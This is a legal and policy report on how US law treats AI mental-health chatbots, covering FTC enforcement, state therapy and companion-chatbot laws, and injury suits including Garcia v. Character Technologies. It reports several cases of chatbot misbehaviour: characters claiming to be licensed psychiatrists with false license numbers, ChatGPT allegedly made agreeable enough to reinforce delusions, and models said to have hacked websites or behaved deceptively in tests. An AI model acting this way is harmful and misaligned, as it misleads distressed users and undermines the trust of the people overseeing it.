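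HeHealth offered an AI app that it said could detect sexually transmitted infections from photographs. After FTC staff questioned its claims, the company withdrew the app and its advertising and agreed to refund US customers whose purchases it had not fulfilled and to delete customers' personal data, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The matter ended without a lawsuit, but staff had also sent HeHealth a formal notice that unsubstantiated health claims are unlawful. A company that makes such claims after receiving this notice can be fined.

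The nearest precedent for software that claims a mental benefit is a 2016 case about the Lumosity brain-training games. Their maker paid $2 million to settle FTC charges that it lacked evidence for several claims, including that the games reduced cognitive impairment associated with conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder. The FTC could make almost the same argument about claims made for a chatbot, so it hardly needs a new legal theory.

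### Promises about mental-health data

The BetterHelp and Cerebral cases concern mental health, but both companies provide care through human professionals. BetterHelp, an online counseling service, promised to keep users' health information private. The FTC alleged that it had shared email addresses and information from health questionnaires with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in refunds, and the final order of July 2023 bans it from sharing health data for advertising.

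In 2024, the telehealth company Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million to settle an FTC case. The FTC alleged that Cerebral had disclosed the sensitive data of nearly 3.2 million people to outside companies, partly through tracking tools, and had made subscriptions hard to cancel. The settlement order bans the company from using or disclosing health information for most advertising.

FTC cases over privacy promises are probably the most useful precedents for AI mental-health apps, because many apps contain trackers that their privacy policies do not name. To bring such a case, the FTC would need the company's privacy promise and a record of where the data went. Obtaining this evidence costs far less than a clinical trial.

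The Health Breach Notification Rule, another privacy rule, caused some confusion in September 2026. It requires companies that hold personal health records to notify users, the FTC and sometimes the media of a breach, as Healthcare Dive explains. A breach can be a hack, but it can also occur when the company shares health data without the user's permission. The FTC announced in a 2021 policy statement that the rule covered health apps, and in 2024 it wrote that position into the rule.

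On September 9, 2026, the FTC rescinded its 2021 policy statement on the Health Breach Notification Rule but left the rule itself in place. CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers* reports that, according to an FTC spokesperson, the rule's 2024 update still covers health apps. Companies therefore have the same legal duties as before. Whether the agency will enforce them is less certain, because Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, was one of two commissioners who voted against the update. The rule also applies only to records that can draw information from more than one source. A chatbot that stores only what users type may therefore fall outside it, while one that also reads sleep data from a watch is probably covered.

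### Complaints and investigations still open

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked what they tell users and parents about the risks, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC issued the orders as part of a market study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. Such studies can take years, but the FTC can use what it learns to open an investigation (Claims Journal, 2025). All seven companies offer general-purpose or companion chatbots, so the study does not cover the companies that sell AI mental-health apps.

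Consumer groups have asked the FTC to move faster. In 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and 22 other groups filed a complaint about chatbot characters that present themselves as licensed therapists. In January of that year, advocacy groups also filed a complaint accusing the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, of deceptive marketing and encouraging emotional dependence. Anyone can file a complaint with the FTC, but the agency has no duty to act on it.

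On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wants records on security incidents and safeguards, as well as privacy policies and marketing materials. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News). Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

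The incidents behind this investigation mostly involve AI models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, not conversations with distressed users. The investigation could still matter for mental-health apps that pay to use these models. If the FTC decides that a supplier overstated its safeguards, an app company that repeated the supplier's assurances would need other evidence to support them.

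In a July 2026 draft policy statement, the FTC also proposed a broader theory of deception, under which AI developers would probably be deceiving users if they steered a model toward undisclosed goals that users do not expect. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the draft does not identify any deceived consumer, and that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what a chatbot says. In mental health, an obvious target would be a company that secretly tunes its chatbot to keep lonely people talking. But the theory could also apply to a company whose chatbot holds back a blunt answer for good clinical reasons, unless the company told users about it.

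### State attorneys general

States have their own laws against deceptive trade practices, and Texas was early in applying its law to claims about AI. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell customers about the limits of its products. It paid no fine and denied wrongdoing.

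The Pieces case did not involve therapy, but the settlement's terms would be appropriate for a company that advertises a crisis detector as "99% accurate." If the company had to publish how it defined and calculated accuracy, buyers could find out what the figure measures.

In August 2025 the same office announced an inquiry into whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed their chatbots as mental-health tools (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children*, 2025). According to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025), the state was also concerned about characters posing as psychologists or therapists without medical oversight. Users create many of these characters, so the companies can argue that a user made the false claim, though this is less convincing if the company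 recommends the character to others.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Iowa's attorney general also accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. Florida had sued in June.

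These suits rely on consumer-protection law, whereas Pennsylvania has sued under its licensing law. They also show that advertising law can apply to a general-purpose chatbot even if nobody sells it as therapy. The states can sue over a broad promise of safety, but they still have to prove that the promise was misleading.

### Where advertising law falls short

Advertising law usually works slowly. The FTC's complaint covers sales of Active Listening from 2023 to mid-2024, and the orders became final in August 2026. In that time, a chatbot company might have replaced its language model several times. The delay matters less for substantiation than for other charges, because the FTC only has to establish what evidence the company had when it made the claim and does not have to reconstruct the old chatbot.

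Another weakness is that the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act alone. According to DLA Piper, to get refunds from Cox without a settlement, the FTC would have had to win an administrative case and then file a second case in federal court. A small app company might reasonably decide that a bold claim is worth the risk.

The FTC also has few staff for this work. Its roughly 1,300 employees at the start of 2025 handled mergers and monopolies as well as consumer protection. DLA Piper counted thirteen AI-washing cases between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. The FTC could not sue the maker of every "AI therapy" app in Apple's store, but the HeHealth matter suggests that a letter from its staff can sometimes be enough.

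Some advertising is too vague to challenge. Lawyers call it puffery, which is praise that no reasonable buyer would treat as fact. Headspace's "your mind's new best friend" is a clear example. "2.3 times faster" is not puffery, because a number implies a measurement. "Clinical-grade" is in between, because it has no fixed meaning but suggests a medical standard.

The FTC Act generally does not cover genuine nonprofits either. The FTC therefore probably had no authority over NEDA's assurance that Tessa "can't go off script", although it could have investigated Cass, the company that ran the software.

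## State laws on AI therapy, professional titles and disclosure

Advertising law restricts misleading claims, but states can also decide who may offer therapy at all, because they license psychologists, counselors and social workers. Since 2025, several states have used that power to restrict software. Some prohibit chatbots from delivering therapy, and others prohibit a chatbot's maker from presenting it as a provider of care. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but regulates disclosure, privacy and advertising. A fourth group of laws covers companion chatbots, including those not sold for mental health.

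### Illinois bans the service

Illinois's governor signed the state's ban on August 4, 2025, and it took effect immediately, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act mentions internet-based AI, but its wording would also cover a scripted chatbot.

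For a company that wants to offer a chatbot in Illinois, the Act comes down to three questions:

1. Is the service therapy? The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. "Improve" makes this much broader than the federal definition of a medical device, because an app can improve a person's mental health without treating any disorder.
2. Does a licensed professional conduct it? Having a clinician watch the conversations is not enough, because the Act forbids professionals to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients. Therabot would fail here even with the staff who supervised it in its trial.
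3. Does an exemption apply? The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that are open to the public and do not "purport to offer" therapy. Peer support has to come from individuals with lived experience, which rules out a chatbot.

An app company would try to claim the self-help exemption, but the exemption is partly circular. It excludes apps that purport to offer therapy, and therapy includes any service to improve mental health, so an app that advertises better mental health arguably loses the exemption. The state could choose a narrower reading, but until it does, companies cannot be sure how much they may promise.

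The Act also restricts therapists, who may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but not to detect clients' emotions or to write treatment plans they have not reviewed. The therapist who put his client's words into ChatGPT while the client watched would probably have broken these rules in Illinois. Software like Berries, which transcribes sessions and drafts notes, remains legal if the client receives a written explanation and consents. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

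The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, with the amount depending partly on the harm done. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. If each conversation counted separately, a company could face penalties of up to $10 million for 1,000 conversations. The Act does not give users a right to sue.

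### Nevada and California restrict what companies call the software

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), or AB 406, took full effect on July 1, 2025, and applies to anyone who operates or provides an AI system. Operators and providers may not state or imply that their system can provide professional mental-health care, that users can get such care by chatting with it, or that it is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor. They are also responsible for what the chatbot tells users, but only if they "knowingly" caused or programmed the statement.

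An app called "AI Therapist" plainly breaks this rule. A general-purpose chatbot that agrees to play a therapist at a user's request is a harder case, because its maker did not write the reply. Nevada would have to show that the company knowingly caused the reply, perhaps with internal records of many similar ones that nobody had corrected.

AB 406 also bars companies from offering any system, regardless of its name, that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. Professional care means diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illness or emotional or behavioral disorders, so this ban is narrower than the one in Illinois. A system prompt with instructions to treat panic disorder with CBT would be strong evidence that a language model was programmed this way.

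Nevada also has a self-help exemption, but it covers only advertisements and other statements about self-help products. As worded, it would not exempt an app that is itself programmed to give professional care. The state's health division can sue for up to $15,000 per violation, but AB 406 does not give users a right to sue.

A separate Nevada rule bars public schools from using AI to perform the duties of a counselor, psychologist or social worker that concern pupils' mental health, although staff may use AI under a policy from the state's education department. The rule could exclude Alongside, the school chatbot that Common Sense Media rated low-risk, if its conversations count as a counselor's work. Students could still download Wysa's consumer app, which the same testers rated "Unacceptable," unless the state acted against that too.

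California's title law is narrower. State law already forbade unlicensed people to use certain professional titles and letters. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), or AB 489, makes those bans enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys AI that uses the same terms in its advertising or in conversation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) describes this part as clarifying existing law. AB 489 also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice.

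Calling a chatbot "Licensed CBT Therapist" would very probably violate California's AB 489. "AI Therapist" is a less clear case, because users can see from the name that they are not dealing with a human. It would be illegal only if California already reserved that use of "therapist" for license holders. AB 489 does not itself require a company to know what its chatbot is saying, so a company might violate it if the model invents a license number in a single conversation.

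Under AB 489, each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and self-help products are not exempt. The law sets no fine of its own and relies on the penalties in the older title laws. The boards that license each profession enforce it and can ask a court to order a company to stop. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists the board's first tasks as a newsletter notice and, if needed, a new enforcement code.

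### Utah allows the chatbots and regulates them

Utah's House Bill 452 regulates AI therapy without banning it. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) applies to a generative chatbot if it holds conversations similar to those a person would have with a therapist, and if its supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental-health condition. Software that only gives scripted output or only matches people with a human therapist is exempt. The scripted Woebot would therefore probably have been exempt, but not the generative version that the company tested.

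Companies have three main duties to users in Utah:

- **Disclosure.** The chatbot must make clear that it is AI before a person first uses it, again after a break of more than seven days, and whenever a user asks.
- **Privacy.** The company may not sell or share users' health information or what they type. There are exceptions for health information that a health-care provider requests with the user's consent, that the user asks to have sent to their health plan, or that a contractor needs to make the chatbot work. The contractor has to follow the federal privacy rules for medical records.
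- **Advertising.** The chatbot must label any advertisement in a conversation and disclose who is behind it. The company may not use what people type to choose or tailor advertisements, except to decide whether to show one for the chatbot itself.

The exception for contractors lets an app send users' messages to another company's language model. Read literally, though, it covers only health information, while the ban covers everything a user types, so the app could not send a message about football. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a regulator is unlikely to enforce the literal wording.

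Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation or sue it. A court can also order the company to give up money it made by breaking the law. Users cannot sue under these provisions.

Separately, the Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots* gives companies a defense if the state accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing laws, for example by practicing therapy without a license. It does not excuse a company that sells users' data or hides that its chatbot is AI. To use the defense, a company must:

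1. write a policy that states what the chatbot is for, what it can and cannot do, and how the company handles 15 matters, including the involvement of licensed therapists and the response to acute danger;
2. file the policy with the state's licensing division and pay a fee;
3. keep records of the underlying models, the training data, its sharing of users' data and its continuing work on safety;
4. show that it was following the policy at the time of the alleged violation.

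These records would cover much of what outsiders could not find out about Woebot and Wysa. But the company has to file only the policy with the state, and it does not have to file revisions after it changes the model. A company that rents a closed model may be unable to describe training data it has never seen, so it could lose the defense.

The policy must also describe tests to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. That goal is sensible but hard to measure, because a company would need thousands of test conversations and a reliable figure for how often human therapy harms people.

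### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the software can do, so a company cannot avoid it by changing its marketing. The bill excludes bots used only for customer service or office work, video-game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

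As passed in 2025, SB 243 requires the operator to:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled;
- maintain and publish a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service;
- warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- tell anyone it knows to be a minor that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexual content.

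From July 2027, operators must also report every year how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures may include many users who were not in crisis, because most of a crisis detector's alerts can be false alarms, as in the earlier illustration.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. It is the only one of these six laws that gives users their own right to sue.

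New York's definition is stricter. Under the New York General Business Law's *Definitions* (2025), a system is an AI companion only if it simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An app that asks every morning how its user slept and whether yesterday's argument still hurts could easily meet all three conditions. The definition excludes customer-service bots and systems mainly designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help.

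The New York General Business Law's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) section requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. The law's *Notifications* (2025) section requires them to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours during a long one. Under the law's *Enforcement* (2025) section, only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 per day.

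Neither state sets a minimum accuracy for crisis detection, so even a procedure that users can bypass as easily as Wysa's might comply.

### Three products compared

Suppose a company sells a generative chatbot as "AI therapy" and later renames it "wellness coach" without changing the software. The table compares how state laws would apply to the product under each name and to a general-purpose chatbot. The entries are interpretations of the statutes, and courts may disagree.

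| Law | "AI therapy" app | Same app as "wellness coach" | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Illegal | Probably illegal if it promises better mental health | Probably outside the law |
| Nevada AB 406 | Illegal | Illegal if programmed to give professional care | Illegal only if the company offers it as care or knowingly makes it pose as a provider |
| California AB 489 | Illegal if it uses a protected title or implies a licensed human | Illegal only if the chatbot does this in conversation | Same as for the wellness coach |
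| Utah HB 452 | Legal, with duties | Same duties if people would still expect help with a condition | Open to argument |
| California SB 243 | Legal, with duties if it can sustain a relationship | No change | Legal, probably with duties |
| New York | Legal, with duties if it meets all three conditions | No change | Open to argument |

Renaming an app protects its developer most under California's title law, which regulates wording. It offers less protection in Nevada and Illinois, where the service itself can be illegal. Even there, an investigator who sees "wellness coach" in an app store has less reason to examine the system prompt.

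The two bans mostly do not cover general-purpose chatbots. Utah's law might, because its test includes what a reasonable person would believe, and many people ask these chatbots for help with distress. A supplier would argue that people also use them for unrelated tasks, such as finding recipes, and that they were not designed to resemble a therapist.

Connecticut takes a different approach for minors. Companies may not offer them a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of "offering mental health services," with narrow exceptions (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Companies therefore can't avoid the rule by renaming a product. But almost any capable language model can talk someone through a panic attack, so companies may have to weaken their products for teenagers or stop teenagers from using them.

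### The 2026 laws and the count of "bans"

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) puts the number of chatbot bills introduced in 2026 at nearly 126, in 37 states. Tobey and colleagues, who are lawyers at DLA Piper, describe the following laws among those that passed:

| State | What it covers | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Most chatbots that simulate human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses | From 2027, limits on claims to be a licensed professional, including a health-care provider, dietitian or attorney; age estimation; crisis procedures with further steps for repeated or severe warning signs |
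| Maine, Tennessee and Vermont | Chatbots designed or presented as able to provide mental-health care | Limits on claims to be a mental-health professional or to provide professional care |
| Rhode Island | Mental-health chatbots in one law and companion chatbots in another | Limits on professional claims, as in Maine; for companions from 2027, disclosure that they are AI and a crisis procedure |

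Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules on August 11, 2026, which may affect how strictly the state applies its law.

Published counts of states that "ban AI therapy" differ because they include different kinds of laws. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists these five states plus Illinois and Nevada. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight laws that deal only with mental-health chatbots. They leave out Colorado, whose law covers chatbots more generally, but include Delaware and Utah. Their total is not a count of bans, since Utah's law permits therapy chatbots.

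A stricter count would include only laws that forbid software to deliver therapy, whatever its maker calls it. Illinois and Nevada clearly qualify. Tobey and colleagues describe the laws in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as restricting what a chatbot claims to be, so the strict count is two if their description is right. A count of states that restrict professional claims would include all seven on Ruder's list and California.

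### Ash leaves Illinois

Slingshot AI blocked its app Ash in Illinois soon after the ban. People who downloaded it there got a message asking them to email their legislators, according to *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025). The message said "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving the unregulated chatbots it was meant to control "free to cause harm." Earkick remained available in Illinois, and its chief executive called the state's law "very muddy."

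Slingshot's decision is hard to reconcile with its later argument to the FDA's advisers that Ash was a wellness product. If Ash only helped people with everyday stress, the company could have tried to claim the self-help exemption. It may have judged that the risk of $10,000 per violation was too high, since "improve" is a broad word.

Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department that enforces the Act, said the aim was to ensure that only licensed therapists do therapy. He argued that therapy takes empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, none of which AI can truly replicate for now. The state also aimed to protect "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers," according to a statement quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider.

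Professional groups promoted similar laws elsewhere. Nevada's association of social workers, NASW-NV, wrote in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it "led the charge" for AB 406, citing both public safety and the integrity of licensed professionals. A health-care union and the California Medical Association sponsored AB 489. These groups' interest in limiting competition is a reason to ask for evidence that the bans make people safer, though it does not make the safety concerns wrong.

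Slingshot's complaint is partly right. The Illinois ban probably does not cover general-purpose chatbots, so people who lose access to Ash can still use ChatGPT. But they are not necessarily worse off. The therapy chatbot Noni and Wysa's consumer app both did badly in independent tests, so an app sold for mental health may be no safer than a general-purpose chatbot. To show that the ban did harm, Slingshot would need to know what its Illinois users did next and how they fared.

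Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot research, made a stronger objection, telling Shastri that Illinois had no clear way for a developer to present evidence that an app is safe and effective. The Act does not provide one, so even an excellent trial would not make such a chatbot legal there. The Reason Foundation similarly warns in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective treatment. The foundation favors lighter regulation, and trials have not yet shown that consumer apps are safe and effective.

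Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills through his work with the National Association of Social Workers, rejected the argument that chatbots make up for the shortage of therapists. He said that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, and that offering a bot to people with serious illness or suicidal thoughts because of a shortage was "such a privileged position." Supporters of the laws told Shastri that they were open to changes.

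### Pennsylvania sues Character.AI

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under the state's existing Medical Practice Act rather than a law about AI. The act forbids practicing medicine, or offering to, without a license, and the state does not have to show that anyone was hurt.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie. The character's profile read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with it about 45,500 times. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication would help, it said this was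 within its "remit as a Doctor." It also claimed to have trained at Imperial College London. When asked, it said it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false license number.

The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks these claims, alone or together, could be evidence that the chatbot held itself out as a doctor. The license number is especially damaging because a careful user would ask about a license. The company could reply that Emilie is a fictional character and that the investigator prompted her claims. It could also argue that software cannot practice medicine. The court would then have to decide whether a company practices medicine by letting a character talk this way, a question courts have had little reason to consider before.

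Other companies have the same problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's tests of characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, all of which gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted. On some sites, the reporter first had to create the doctor by writing a description. Those results are weaker evidence of deception, since a user who has just invented a doctor should know it isn't real.

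The Shapiro Administration, the governor's office behind the suit, asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the conduct while the case continues. The claims were still allegations when Cooley discussed the case in late June. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reports that Kentucky has brought a separate action against the same company under its consumer-protection law, accusing it of exposing minors to harm. The Pennsylvania suit, the best-known state case about a chatbot posing as a clinician, relies on a law that predates these chatbots. The clearest effects of the newer therapy laws so far have been companies' own decisions, such as Ash's departure from Illinois.

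### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025, a presidential executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold federal funds from states with burdensome AI rules. The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that the order does not have the force of an act of Congress. It cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade judges to strike the law down.

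One of the two legal grounds the order names is that state laws interfere with commerce between states, which the Constitution leaves largely to Congress. Slingshot could cite its own experience, because it had to treat Illinois users differently from everyone else. But states have long licensed health professionals separately, and a therapist who moves from Illinois to Nevada also faces different rules.

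The other ground is the First Amendment. It is a weak defense for giving a false license number, because states may punish misleading commercial claims. Nevada's law is more open to challenge because it can also forbid true claims. Even if a good trial showed that a chatbot treated depression as well as a therapist does, its maker could not advertise it in Nevada as capable of professional care.

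Nelson Mullins thought the uncertainty might lead states to adjust their timetables. States kept legislating, and nine of the twelve companion-chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues describe are due to take effect in 2027. A company that sells an "AI therapist" in Illinois still risks the fine despite the executive order, unless a court blocks the state's ban or Congress overrides it.

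## Who is liable when a user is harmed

Most of the new state laws leave enforcement to the state, so an injured user or a bereaved family usually has to rely on ordinary injury law. No court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's injury yet. By mid-October 2026, there had been settlements, a few early rulings and a growing number of pending suits.

### What an injured user has to prove

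A suit usually combines several claims, because each has a different weak point.

| Claim | What the user must prove | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused the injury | Courts hesitate to make one party responsible for another's suicide |
| Design defect | The product's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury | A chatbot may be a service, and its words may not count as a product |
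| Failure to warn | The company should have known of a risk, gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the injury | The user might have ignored the warning |
| Misrepresentation | The company made a false statement of fact, and the user relied on it and suffered for it | Few users can show which statement they relied on |
| Unlicensed practice | The software did work that the law reserves for license holders, and this caused the injury | Mostly the state enforces licensing laws, and a missing license does not injure anyone by itself |

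Causation is hard to prove for all of these claims, because people who confide in a chatbot are often already unwell. In the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both points help OpenAI, but his family can also use the first, since the referrals suggest that the software detected danger about 100 times and the conversations still continued.

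Statistics about users in general may not be enough to prove that a chatbot caused a particular user's harm. Suppose a study found that a chatbot raised the yearly risk of a suicide attempt from 2 in 1,000 users to 3 in 1,000. Two of every three attempts would have happened anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one is about a third. The standard in a civil court is "more likely than not," which statistics alone would meet only if the risk more than doubled. A transcript can supply the missing evidence if it shows, for instance, that the chatbot discouraged the user from telling anyone.

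The user must also show how much care the company owed. A therapist must exercise the skill of a competent member of the profession, which includes assessing a suicidal client's risk. A software company can reply that it has no license, never took on a client, and owes only the ordinary care of any business. The user's best answer is that a company doing a therapist's work should meet a therapist's standard. Courts have often accepted this argument against unlicensed people, but they still require proof that poor care caused the injury.

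### The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones* and that the app's design caused his death. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025 (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

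The company argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company's motion relied on many earlier cases in which courts had dismissed claims that a media or technology company's speech led a minor to suicide or homicide. The company also argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbots write.

Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." She reasoned that speech must express something, and cited a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a website uses a language model to select which posts to remove.

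In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, FIRE, a free-speech group, called Conway's analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, because readers can take ideas from a text no matter who or what wrote it. But Conway postponed the question rather than deciding it against the company. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, also points to her words "at this stage."

In response to the product liability claims, the company said Character.AI was a service, not a product. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, including those in *Dungeons & Dragons* books, but a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a plaintiff blamed its design for a crash. Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages or the human mannerisms of its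 characters, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app." This distinction is difficult to apply to a chatbot because users experience a design choice such as making it agreeable only through its words.

Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, based on a general Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, has to take precautions. Conway did not accept that the company had a special relationship with Sewell like that of a hospital with a patient in its custody. A chatbot company can therefore owe its users a duty of care in Florida even if its role is nothing like a clinician's.

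The failure-to-warn claim went ahead because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger. A claim under Florida's deceptive-practices law also went ahead, because she alleged that Sewell thought the characters were real. He had talked to one that the app presented as a "licensed CBT therapist," but Garcia had not alleged that he believed it was licensed. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because there had been no physical contact and the company's conduct had not been directed at Garcia herself.

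The parties settled before trial, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true, including whether the app's design caused Sewell's death. It also did not decide whether chatbot output is protected speech. Other courts may follow Conway's reasoning, but they do not have to.

### The settlements and the bankruptcy

Character Technologies agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. Other families had accused the service of sending their children sexual content or encouraging self-harm, suicide or violence. After the suits began, the company added pop-ups with mental-health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits probably contributed to those changes,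 but a settlement is not a finding of fault, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." Character.AI also faced competition from ChatGPT and Gemini, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence that injury suits alone can close a chatbot company.

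Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for what Picchi's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes as a non-exclusive, perpetual license to Character.AI's intellectual property. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and a planned auction that starts from Disney's bid. The company says it will shut down the service if no sale goes through.

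For people with claims against the company, the filing has several consequences under general bankruptcy law:

- Suits against the company stop automatically unless a judge lets them continue. Government actions to enforce the law, such as Pennsylvania's licensing suit, can usually go on.
- Anyone with a claim has to file it by a deadline. A family that connects a child's illness with the app a year later may be too late.
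- Injured users normally rank behind lenders who hold collateral and share what is left with other unsecured creditors. So does a family still waiting for settlement money. If the sale raised $20 million and there were $50 million in equally ranked debts, each creditor would get at most 40 cents on the dollar, before the costs of the bankruptcy itself.
- A buyer can often acquire the assets free of old claims.

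The 40-cent figure may be too low, because the company reported assets of $50 million to $100 million. But a struggling company's software can sell for much less than its stated value. Claimants may recover more by pursuing the company's insurance or another defendant with more money, such as Google, which the bankruptcy does not automatically protect.

### The suits against OpenAI

In February 2026 a judge ordered twelve suits against OpenAI to be coordinated, and they are now titled the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Under coordination, one judge manages the preparation for trial, but each plaintiff still has to prove an individual injury. KFF Health News described the cases as being consolidated into a class action, which is a different procedure. The order paused the cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a judge was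 assigned to all of them. The Raine family opposed coordination, and OpenAI supported it.

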